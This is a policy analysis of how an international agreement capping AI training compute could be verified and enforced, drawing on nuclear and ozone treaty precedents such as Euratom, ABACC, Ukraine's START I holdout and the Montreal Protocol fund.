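Koopmanschap and Barten therefore put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues give the same figure for what intelligence services could probably find. But the public evidence for it is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. It was not tested on sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

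The true limit could be lower, since intelligence agencies have unpublished methods. It could also be higher, because these estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out actively concealed sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

More efficient chips will make the problem worse, because satellite images show buildings and cooling equipment but not computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers, or about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, or about 2,300 per megawatt. At that density, a 10-megawatt site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents.

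Remote detection can thus reassure A and B about C only if the agreement's ceiling is high enough. C would struggle to hide the 100,000 H100-equivalents needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, but satellites cannot reliably find the 1,000 needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time.

In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They settled that year for a treaty that banned tests only where each could detect the other's explosions without entering its territory. Members of a compute agreement could respond to a holdout similarly, by setting a limit on training runs high enough that they could detect violations from outside. They would then have to tolerate every run below the limit.

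### Inspecting sites

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could start immediately if states allowed it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and timing-based location checks as new but not invasive.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes inspections as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form of auditing, which adds destructive tests of sample hardware and constant checks for deception, is not yet feasible.

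Even a simple count of servers can be wrong. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives cites a press report that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had disguised other servers as the ones they had already sent to China. A government could arrange a more elaborate deception than a smuggler, and would have more time to prepare.

Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors work with the host country's authorities to find smaller sites. The authorities could require owners to report any cluster of more than 16 H100s, search distributors' sales records and interview technicians who know how to build data centres. These powers could make inspection effective in a state that has joined the agreement and wants to prove its good faith, but they don't help with a state that has stayed outside it.

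### Checking what declared chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to establish that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle provide separate evidence. One uses security features inside the chips to record what they run. Two use equipment outside the chips: network taps that copy the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence services and interviews with staff.

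Several of these methods support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre logs its work, and inspectors rerun a sample of the jobs to check the log. They then add up the time the logged jobs would take and check whether the remaining time is enough for a violation. A site with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of the site's time, or more than 99% at a site with 100,000 chips.

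Rerunning jobs could expose a company's models or a government's secrets, so Harack and colleagues propose checking the work in a neutral data centre that the rival states build and guard together. For each piece of data or code, the operator's equipment first produces a short string of characters that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if someone changed them. The operator later sends the original to the data centre, where computers confirm the match, test the work against the rules and release only the result.

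The strings could come from "confidential computing" features that some leading chips already have, or from new equipment attached to the network. Harack and colleagues think the network equipment might take as little as several months to develop and install, but that new features inside chips would take years to spread. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a version of the network approach that monitors the link between a data centre and the outside world. It does not cover undeclared chips.

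A cruder option is to make training impractical. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model across many groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

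| Method | What exists | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips | A few factories with their own records | Tracking every chip to a monitored site |
| Remote location checks | Nvidia's tool, on more than 100,000 processors | Resistance to tampering by a government |
| Satellite detection | A program that found all sites above 10 megawatts in one sample | Finding sites that a government hides |
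| Site inspections | Decades of nuclear practice; ready for counting chips | Detecting sophisticated deception |
| Checking workloads | Some components, such as confidential computing | A complete system that rivals would trust |

Estimates of when the last item might be ready vary widely. Harack and colleagues' favourable judgement assumes five years of serious effort. The experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board about verification built into hardware gave answers ranging from an optimistic two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but warn that a violator could probably get round the technical layers until much more research is done. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their effectiveness would depend on how many insiders knew of a violation and how loyal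 they were.

Baker and colleagues also study only uses of thousands of chips for several months, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is smaller than that. Their optimism therefore applies less well to the agreement Scher and colleagues propose than to one with a higher ceiling.

These checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the checks would still have some value even if a few small secret sites remained, because a violator could not use a secretly developed method in the largest data centres.

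Verification might do less to convince a third country that the members are complying. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a security processor for the same device, which would lock if the processors disagreed. A country outside both blocs could then trust the device as long as it believed the blocs would not collude. But France or India might suspect that an agreement between Washington and Beijing involved collusion. They would probably want an international body with its own inspectors, which would be hard to reconcile with Washington's opposition to global governance of AI.

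### When 2% of the chips are missing

Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and inspectors cannot account for 2% of them. Both numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. The missing 200,000 chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two weeks, at the earlier rate of 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip per day.

Inspectors would have to get the error below 1% to be sure that the missing chips could not complete such a run within a month. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the error would have to be below 0.01%, or one chip in ten thousand.

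The assumed error is plausible. A million unaccounted-for chips out of 20.2 million would be about 5%, though that count includes chips of different power and comes from researchers with no inspection rights. An agreement with inspectors should produce a much more accurate count, but the error would have to be several hundred times smaller to enforce the lower ceiling this way.

The missing chips would be less dangerous than the calculation implies. Some would be broken, in storage or counted twice, and the rest would probably belong to many owners. A site holding all 200,000 would be about as large as Google's in Omaha, which Epoch AI values at $9 billion and which satellites can easily see. A violator could instead spread the chips over 200 sites of 1,000 each, but would then have to train one model across all of them. As a precaution, Harack and colleagues assume that training this way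 will become possible with little loss of efficiency.

Nuclear inspectors have long faced the same difficulty. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that it could not account for 206 kilograms of plutonium at its Tokai reprocessing plant, about 3% of all the plutonium separated there. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Japan later attributed most of the gap to plutonium lost in waste and errors in earlier estimates, and inspectors found no sign that anyone had diverted it. Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium dissolved in acid, because inspectors can count them one by one.

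C's refusal also matters less if A and B cannot count their own chips accurately. In the earlier example, A and B had five million chips each and C had 100,000. If A and B could not account for 2% of their chips, the total unaccounted for would be 200,000, twice C's whole stock. Each would have more reason to worry about the other than about C, and little reason to offer C large concessions before they had improved their own count.

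### Euratom and the choice of inspector

A state may accept inspection but object to who carries it out. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had its own inspectors for civilian nuclear material in its six member countries from about 1960. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, which are accounts and inspections that check whether anyone has diverted material to weapons.

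Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany resisted direct inspection by the IAEA. They argued that it would duplicate Euratom's work and divide the community, because France, the sixth member, had nuclear weapons and had not joined the treaty. West Germany also worried about its industrial secrets. The Soviet Union objected that if Euratom's inspectors did all the work, its members would in effect be inspecting themselves.

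The five signed the treaty but delayed ratification until they had acceptable terms. An agreement signed in April 1973 let Euratom keep its own accounts and inspectors. The IAEA would check Euratom's findings by observing its inspections and making independent measurements. Routine inspections would concentrate on agreed points where inspectors could measure the flow of nuclear material without seeing the whole plant. The five countries ratified the treaty together in May 1975, and the safeguards agreement took effect in February 1977.

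In this case, a compromise on verification turned five conditional holdouts into members, but not until almost seven years after the treaty opened for signature. The delay didn't block the treaty, which had entered into force without them in 1970. The compromise was also fairly easy to reach, since none of the five was trying to build a bomb and all relied on American protection. It still left two sets of inspectors doing overlapping work, and Euratom and the IAEA had to agree on a new division of labour in 1992.

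European governments might demand something similar in a compute agreement. The European Commission already supervises developers of the largest AI models under the AI Act. Its officials could inspect European data centres while an international body checked their work. France might accept this more readily than American or Chinese inspectors at Mistral.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

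Argentina and Brazil took the opposite route, starting with visits between the two countries and adding international inspectors later. In the 1980s, both had uranium enrichment plants closed to international inspectors, and both rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. After both countries returned to civilian government, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites.

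In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's sites for the agency. That December the two governments and ABACC signed an agreement with the IAEA that lets it verify material in both countries while taking ABACC's work into account. The agreement took effect in March 1994. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

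The arrangement let two holdouts from a global treaty accept inspections before joining it. Each could present the inspections as a bargain between equals. For other countries, the IAEA's role mattered more, because two neighbours who inspected only each other could in theory cover for each other.

However, relations had improved before the two countries created the agency. Their military governments had gone, and they were already building a common market. Neither was close to having a bomb. Inspection helped make an existing change of policy believable and lasting, but there is little sign that it caused the change. The United States and China could follow the same sequence, with mutual visits to a few data centres before an international body joined, but they do not yet have the political settlement that made it work in South America.

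### Where inspection runs out

A treaty cannot require non-members to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a member's refusal to cooperate as a violation, as nuclear inspectors in effect do. A non-member that refuses breaks no promise, and its refusal doesn't prove anything about what it has. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, let the IAEA inspect some nuclear sites, but not those they use for weapons. A member can also leave. North Korea expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty weeks later and tested a bomb in 2006.

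A state can refuse verification because it has real secrets to protect, or it can use secrecy as a pretext. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location and capacity may reveal strategically sensitive information. It also thinks that confidential computing would probably not withstand every attack by a state. If inspectors also had to enter chip factories, Taiwan would expose the manufacturing methods on which its importance depends.

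Brazil had a similar dispute with the IAEA in 2004, when it covered the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant with panels to protect their design. Inspectors at first insisted on seeing more. The compromise let them examine the pipes and measure the uranium going in and out, while the machines stayed hidden. Network taps offer a comparable compromise for data centres, since they monitor what goes in and out of the hardware. But anyone who could read that traffic might learn far more than Brazil's inspectors could from examining pipes and measuring uranium, so the operator would have to trust the equipment that analyses it.

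Detecting a violation does not stop it, either. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends when inspectors find one, leaving open what should happen next. Similarly, the American chip-tracking bill would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off, according to Infobae.

Foster wants to go further next year, with a bill requiring advanced chips to verify a licence before they connect. That would provide a remedy even against a country outside the agreement, as long as it used American chips. But it would also let Washington disable a friendly country's data centres in an unrelated dispute. Countries in the Gulf and South-East Asia would then have a strong reason to buy Chinese chips, unless Beijing had agreed to impose the same requirement.

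## Can payments or penalties bring a holdout in?

Verification helps the members of an agreement judge how much a holdout matters, but it gives the holdout no reason to join. To bring it in, the members have to reward joining or penalize staying out. In the early 1990s, the United States and Russia compensated Ukraine for letting a nuclear treaty take effect, and the members of a treaty on the ozone layer used payments and trade limits to recruit China and India. Both treaties got the members they needed, but Russia later broke a promise that was part of Ukraine's compensation.

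### How Ukraine came to hold up START I

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 long-range warheads each. Five months later the Soviet Union broke up. About 1,900 of its long-range warheads were in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Others were in Belarus and Kazakhstan.

Ukraine would have struggled to keep these weapons. *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer 2011), a history by a former American ambassador to Kyiv, describes a meeting soon after independence at which Ukrainian officers and officials considered keeping them. Many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service life within the decade, and a nuclear industry to maintain them would cost billions of dollars. Launching a missile also required orders from both the Russian and Ukrainian presidents. The government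 never made this review public, perhaps because disclosure would have weakened its bargaining position.

Ukraine's power over START I came largely from others' choices. American officials first gave Moscow time to settle matters with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, but Moscow failed. On 23 May 1992 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed the Lisbon Protocol, which made the four former Soviet states parties to the treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as states without nuclear weapons, "in the shortest possible time". In a separate letter Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, promised to eliminate every nuclear weapon on Ukrainian territory within seven years.

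That November the Russian parliament approved START I but refused to let it take effect until all three had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*. Russia meant the condition to pressure Ukraine, but it also gave Ukraine a formal veto over the treaty. Delay was a problem for Washington too, because START II, a follow-on treaty with deeper cuts, had to wait for START I.

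### The parliament's price list

Belarus joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994. Ukraine held out for security guarantees, payment for the uranium in the warheads, and help paying to destroy missiles and silos. According to a Russian account, two Ukrainian members of parliament told a Washington seminar in September 1992 that a "temporary nuclear status" made the West more receptive to requests for aid. Pifer thinks American officials encouraged this attitude. For two years they discussed little with Kyiv except nuclear weapons, which may have made the weapons seem more valuable for bargaining.

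Russia and Ukraine tried to settle the matter between themselves. In September 1993 their presidents announced that all the warheads would go to Russia within two years of ratification, in exchange for reactor fuel. The deal collapsed almost immediately. Critics in Kyiv said Kravchuk had given away too much, and Russia accused the Ukrainians of removing the word "all" from the text.

On 18 November the Ukrainian parliament, the Rada, ratified START I with thirteen reservations. The Supreme Rada of Ukraine (1993) claimed the weapons as state property and rejected the promise to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It agreed to eliminate only 36% of the launchers and 42% of the warheads, which would have let Ukraine keep about 1,100 of its 1,900 warheads. It also demanded guarantees against attack and economic pressure, foreign money for dismantling, and compensation for the uranium, including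 that in the short-range nuclear weapons Russia had already removed in 1992. The deputies justified reopening the terms by saying that Ukraine "has not negotiated the Treaty".

Most of the demands in the resolution were conditions that others could meet, though American officials feared that Ukraine was refusing to disarm. A former Ukrainian diplomat later described the resolution as a list of the issues Kyiv needed to resolve, and the Rada's actions over the next three months support his reading.

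### What Ukraine received

Negotiators from Ukraine, Russia and the United States worked out most of a deal in Washington in early January 1994. Under the *January 14 Trilateral Statement* (1994), Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia within ten months. In the same period, Russia would send Ukraine fuel for nuclear power stations containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. The United States would advance Russia $60 million to cover early expenses and give Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling. Because the warheads and the fuel moved at the same time, neither Ukraine nor Russia had to trust the other for long.

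The presidents put two other terms in private letters. Kravchuk promised that the last warhead would leave Ukraine by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want to defend in parliament. Yeltsin promised compensation for the short-range weapons, a promise Moscow wanted to hide from other former Soviet republics in case they asked for the same. In February the two governments agreed that Russia would write off $400–520 million of Ukrainian debt. This cost Russia little, since it was unlikely to collect what Ukraine owed it for gas.

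On 3 February the Rada approved START I again, this time without the conditions, by 260 votes to 3. A month later Clinton and Kravchuk set out a larger package in their *Joint Statement on Development of U.S.-Ukrainian Friendship and Partnership* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994). It came to about $700 million, including economic aid.

Even then, the Rada caused one more delay in November, when it voted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty but described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. Russia would not accept that wording. American officials suggested that Ukraine's new president, Leonid Kuchma, attach a diplomatic note stating that his country was joining without nuclear weapons. The negotiators agreed on the note a few hours before a ceremony in Budapest on 5 December. At the ceremony, the United States, Russia and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, which gave Ukraine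 their security assurances, and START I took effect, forty months after it was signed.

| Promise to Ukraine | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel from Russia | 100 tons of low-enriched uranium in ten months, then more | Deliveries began by April 1994 and continued with minor delays |
| Debt relief from Russia | $400–520 million | Settled after a last-minute dispute in May 1996 |
| American disarmament aid | $177 million committed, $175 million more intended | Helped Ukraine destroy its silos, the last in October 2001 |
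| American economic aid | Up to $350 million for 1994 | Ukraine became one of the largest recipients of American aid |
| Respect for borders and no use of force | – | Russia broke this promise in 2014 and 2022 |

The deal was inexpensive for what it achieved. Much of the American money paid for destroying missiles that Ukraine could not afford to destroy itself, which left Ukraine little profit. But Ukraine also faced an implied penalty, because its officials understood that keeping the weapons would cut the country off from normal relations with the West. When Kravchuk had second thoughts two days before the January signing, Clinton warned him of major damage to relations with the United States. An opposition leader quoted in the Deseret News' *3-Way Pact Sets Stage for Ukraine Disarmament* said Kravchuk had "shamefully surrendered to American and Russian pressure". The record does not show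 how much of Ukraine's consent came from the payments and how much from fear of isolation.

### The promise that failed

In the Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it, and not to coerce it economically, but they did not promise to defend it. They agreed to ask the United Nations Security Council to act if someone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons, though Russia has a veto there, and to consult in any other dispute.

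American officials had designed the text to be weak. They wanted to avoid a treaty that the Senate would have to approve, and James Baker, Secretary of State when the idea first arose, agreed only to restate commitments that the United States had already made to other countries. The officials wrote "assurances" because "guarantees" suggested the protection that NATO allies receive. Ukrainian and Russian each use one word for both, so the American delegation stated for the negotiating record that the weaker meaning applied.

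Russia seized Crimea in March 2014. Ukraine asked for the consultations provided for in the *Memorandum on Security Assurances in Connection with Ukraine's Accession to the Treaty* (1994), but the Russian foreign minister did not attend. His ministry argued that Russia had given the assurances to Ukraine's "legitimate government" and not to the people who took power after President Yanukovych left, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine, Nuclear Weapons, and Security Assurances at a Glance*. This is a poor argument because the memorandum's promises are to Ukraine, not to a particular government. Russia had also confirmed the assurances in 2009. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the United Nations in October 2014. Russia launched a full invasion in February 2022.

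The timing of each benefit helps explain why Ukraine received the fuel and the money but not the security. Russia and the United States delivered the first fuel and aid while Ukraine still had warheads to withhold. The security assurances mattered most after the last trains carrying warheads left on 31 May 1996, when Ukraine had nothing left to withhold. They also depended on the restraint of Russia, the country Ukraine feared most. The United States and Britain kept their promises in the narrow sense that neither attacked Ukraine. Both have since sent it a great deal of military aid, but the memorandum did not oblige them to.

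Ukraine may still have been right to give up the weapons. A working arsenal might have deterred Russia, but Ukraine would have had to build a nuclear industry during an economic collapse, against the wishes of both Moscow and Washington. In return for giving the weapons up, it got two decades of better relations with the West. The practical lesson is that a holdout should discount any promise it will need only after it has given up its leverage, and the states recruiting it should expect it to do so.

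### Trade limits and a fund for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and electronics factories. Although it is not an arms agreement, its members also worried about what countries outside it could do. China and India used few CFCs in 1987, but hundreds of millions of their households had no refrigerator yet. If those households had all bought models that used CFCs, they could have offset much of the members' cuts.

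The treaty penalized non-members by restricting their trade with members. Members had to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. They later banned imports of non-members' refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products containing CFCs. A country could avoid these restrictions without joining if it showed that it met the same standards as members.

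The Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-members mattered most to exporters. South Korea, which sold cars and electronics around the world, joined in 1992, and observers usually give the threat to its exports as a main reason. Taiwan could not join, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it cut its use of CFCs anyway to protect its trade. That is an encouraging precedent for a compute agreement, which would need Taiwan to comply even though it might not be able to sign.

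Developing countries that used little of the chemicals had ten extra years to comply. China and India still refused to join, arguing that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and should pay for the substitutes. Both countries could make CFCs themselves and had enormous home markets, so the trade limits worried them less than they worried South Korea.

In London in June 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund to cover developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra expense of doing without the chemicals. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India both joined the treaty. The United States, which had opposed new money until a few weeks earlier, accepted the fund on the understanding that it set no precedent. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.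 The fund has paid out roughly $4 billion.

The fund's rule kept the price down by letting a government claim only what compliance cost it, not what its consent was worth to everyone else. Holdouts accepted this partly because the trade limits had made refusal expensive. In the example of A, B and C, a penalty of 3 for staying out would cut C's minimum price from 4 to 1. Combining payments with trade limits also fits Barrett's finding that payments alone do little for a treaty that no outside authority enforces.

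The ozone treaty had advantages that a compute agreement would lack. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so a country could join and still have refrigerators. A country that obeyed a limit on training large models could not make up the lost training by switching to other chips. Scientists could also measure CFCs in the air from anywhere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned type were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China, although the fund had paid China to close its CFC factories. Emissions then fell. Without those measurements, the members might not have known that some Chinese factories were ignoring the ban they had paid for.

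### Chips as a reward and a penalty

Access to advanced chips could serve as both a payment and a penalty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that regulate their AI developers to an agreed standard, and an international agency would check compliance. A country that failed could qualify later by improving its rules.

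Belfield expects the incentive to last because chips are hard to stockpile. Newer generations make them uncompetitive within a few years, so a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying. Members could therefore withhold the next delivery if a country broke the rules, just as Russia could withhold fuel from Ukraine and Ukraine could withhold warheads from Russia.

The plan works less well on the countries that make the chips. Taiwan and South Korea don't need anyone's permission to use their own factories, and the Netherlands sells the machines that other countries need. Belfield expects these suppliers to take part because they worry about China's capabilities and value their alliance with the United States. Worry about China would be a much weaker reason to join if China were a founding member. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely,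 so he designed his proposal for a different coalition from the one Scher and colleagues want.

A strict ceiling on training would also reduce the value of the reward. Belfield's plan would let a country that followed the rules use its chips to train very large models. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would prevent this, although the country could still use the chips to run existing models for its hospitals, companies and government offices.

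The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which supports the draft by Scher and colleagues, proposes offering members time on the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay more of the cost of monitoring. Countries outside the coalition would lose access to new chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. If a country with many chips still refused to join, it could face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could disable or destroy a project close to superintelligence, in any country.

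| Incentive | Who would want it most | Can members withdraw it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Gulf states, India and others building data centres | Only future deliveries | Inspectors have more chips to watch |
| Cloud services | Countries with few chips | Yes, immediately | The user depends on a foreign host |
| Research benefits | Most countries, especially poorer ones | Not after publication | Outsiders may benefit too |
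| Security guarantees | Taiwan | Yes, as Ukraine found | Hard to make believable |
| Compensation | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Yes, if members pay yearly | Disputes over the amount |

### Comparing the rewards

Cloud services would be the safest reward the members could offer, because the chips would stay in data centres that inspectors already watch. They would also be affordable. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour when it estimated its training costs in 2024. At that price, renting 10,000 chips for a year would cost about $175 million. That much computing power would be a substantial gift to a country with no large data centre of its own.

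A holdout might be wary of an offer of cloud access. If its government moved tax or hospital systems onto foreign servers, it could be cut off in an unrelated dispute, and the host might be able to read its data. France and the United Arab Emirates want data centres at home partly for this reason, and they would probably regard cloud access as a poor substitute. The offer is more likely to attract countries that could not have undermined the agreement. Recruiting them could still help, because a developer leaving a member state would have fewer places to go.

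Shared research has a different drawback as an incentive to join. If members used their supervised computers to find a malaria treatment and published it, countries outside the agreement would benefit without joining. Keeping the treatment for members would let people elsewhere die because their governments had not joined. It would be more acceptable to reserve scientific training, joint laboratories and early access to scientific software for members. These benefits are valuable, but they would be unlikely to persuade a government that hoped to build its own frontier model.

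Taiwan would want protection more than money. An assurance from Beijing would resemble Russia's assurance to Ukraine, since it would come from the state Taiwan most fears. A firm American guarantee would be worth more, but China would hardly accept one in an agreement it was negotiating with Washington. The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan in 1980 after recognising Beijing. American law now provides for selling Taiwan defensive weapons, but does not commit the United States to fight for it.

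But Taiwan would give up less than Ukraine did. Ukraine handed over its warheads permanently, whereas TSMC would keep its factories and engineers under an agreement that only tracked or limited its output. If the United States broke a promise, Taiwan could stop sharing production records the next day. An agreement could preserve this leverage by letting suppliers renew their cooperation each year and by not requiring them to dismantle factories or move them abroad. The drawback for Washington and Beijing is that the suppliers would also keep their veto.

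### What a supplier might charge

Lost income is easier to estimate for the Netherlands and Japan. ASML's finance chief estimated that a complete ban on servicing in China would cost the company 14–15% of its revenue, or €4.6–4.9 billion a year based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion.

That lost revenue is an upper bound on fair compensation for a servicing ban, because ASML would no longer have to pay for the parts, wages and materials that go into the lost sales. The same estimate put the fall in operating income at 16–17%, or a little under €2 billion a year based on ASML's 2025 operating income of roughly €11 billion. Fair compensation would probably fall between the two figures at first, because a company cannot cut staff and factory space immediately, and then move towards the lower one.

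The United States and China could afford even the upper figure, which is well below the $9 billion that Epoch AI estimates Google's data centre in Omaha is worth. But that figure covers only one company and a restriction aimed at one country. A worldwide cap on chip production would cost suppliers much more. Machines account for about three-quarters of ASML's revenue, so if a cap halved its machine sales, the company would lose about €12 billion a year in revenue. Tokyo Electron would also have a claim, as would TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, whose claims could be far larger. An agreement that limited the use of chips but not their production would avoid most of these costs.

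Following the ozone fund's example, a joint board could audit each supplier's lost profit and pay the same share of it to all of them. No supplier would then gain by signing last, as long as the board made no exceptions. Estimating what a company would have sold without the agreement would cause arguments, because demand for chips changes so quickly. ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20% in 2026 even without a servicing ban, so a payment based on 2025 sales would be too generous.

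Payments would also not address the Dutch complaint that Washington decides what the Netherlands may export. Giving suppliers seats on the board would address it more directly.

### The side effects

Paying holdouts gives other states a reason to hold out. Ukraine's example only partly supports this worry. By stalling, Ukraine won terms that Russia had not offered at the start. But Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had caused far less trouble, received similar security assurances in Budapest, and the Trilateral Statement recognised that they too should be compensated for their uranium. When early signatories automatically get whatever a later one negotiates, they lose nothing by signing early, and a holdout has to consider that the payers will have to grant each concession several times over. Russia hid the debt relief because it understood this.

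A state might also build something to be paid for closing it. Under a separate climate scheme in the 2000s, chemical plants in China and India earned credits for destroying a powerful greenhouse gas they produced as waste. The credits were worth so much more than the cost of destroying the gas that some plants appear to have produced extra gas. The ozone fund guarded against this by refusing to pay for converting any factory capacity installed after July 1995. A compute agreement could similarly refuse to pay for data centres whose construction began after a fixed date, preferably one before the negotiations became public.

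Chips given as a reward create a more serious problem, because the recipient can use them to do what the agreement forbids. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A country given 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days if it later threw out the inspectors. Members could reduce the danger by sending chips in small batches, or by making the links between them too slow for large training runs. Cloud access avoids most of the risk, so chips make sense as a reward mainly for countries that would refuse anything less and that already accept inspection.

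Penalties can lead a holdout to build its own supply. Belfield acknowledges this risk, along with smuggling and resentment in countries such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but thinks an independent supply chain for advanced chips is years or decades away. That seems right for a country starting from nothing, since even China, after years of trying and with a large domestic industry, still depends on foreign machines for its best chips. The MIRI team warns of another possible response that needs no chip factory, in which researchers outside the agreement find ways to train dangerous models with less computing power. It expects this to take a country with few chips many years.

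North Korea is a counterexample to the MIRI team's claim that its case shows how other countries can deal with a state that defies a ban, because it kept its nuclear weapons and built more despite sanctions that did great damage to its economy. Its government evidently considered the weapons worth that damage. A government that felt the same way about AI and already had enough chips would need only weeks to finish a forbidden training run, and sanctions rarely work that fast.

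## Which membership rules leave no outsider with a veto?

States that cannot buy or force a holdout's consent can try to write an agreement that can take effect without it. Membership rules determine whether a country can hold up everyone else by not signing. They cannot take away a country's chips or factories, so they leave its supply veto and its outside capability intact.

### Who has to ratify

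| Starting rule | Whose refusal stops the treaty | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every negotiating state consents | Any of them | Conference on Disarmament | One objection ends the talks |
| Every state on a named list ratifies | Any state on the list | The 1996 test ban, with its list of 44 | Nobody can be dropped later |
| States with a set share of something ratify | Any state whose share the others cannot replace | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | New vetoes appear when a large state leaves |
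| A small core ratifies and others may join later | Only members of the core | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The treaty may start without states it needs |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty could take effect once the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any forty other countries had ratified it, so the delay by Euratom's five non-nuclear members did not hold it up.

Negotiators still have reasons to require more than a small core of members. A government may not want to restrain itself before its competitors do, and a high threshold protects it from having to. Thresholds can also discourage free riding. Grabisch and colleagues list thresholds among the devices theorists have used to enlarge the small groups their models predict.

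In the earlier example of ten states, each state that restrained itself lost 5 and gave every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. Only three cooperated. Suppose their treaty applies only while at least eight states belong to it. With eight members, each gains 11 (eight times 2, minus 5). If one left, the treaty would lapse and that state would get nothing, so it stays. The threshold makes the group larger by giving each of the eight a veto.

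Most thresholds in actual treaties apply only at the start, so they do not stop members from leaving later. For example, Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, and the treaty continued without it.

### How the Kyoto Protocol gave Russia a veto

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Under Article 25, it could enter into force only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including enough industrialised countries to account for at least 55% of the industrialised countries' total carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 (UN Treaty Collection, *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*).

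Under a rule like this, a country can block the treaty if

s > W − T

where s is the country's share, W is the combined share of all the countries still willing to join (including that one), and T is the threshold. In other words, the others can do without a country only if its share is no bigger than their margin.

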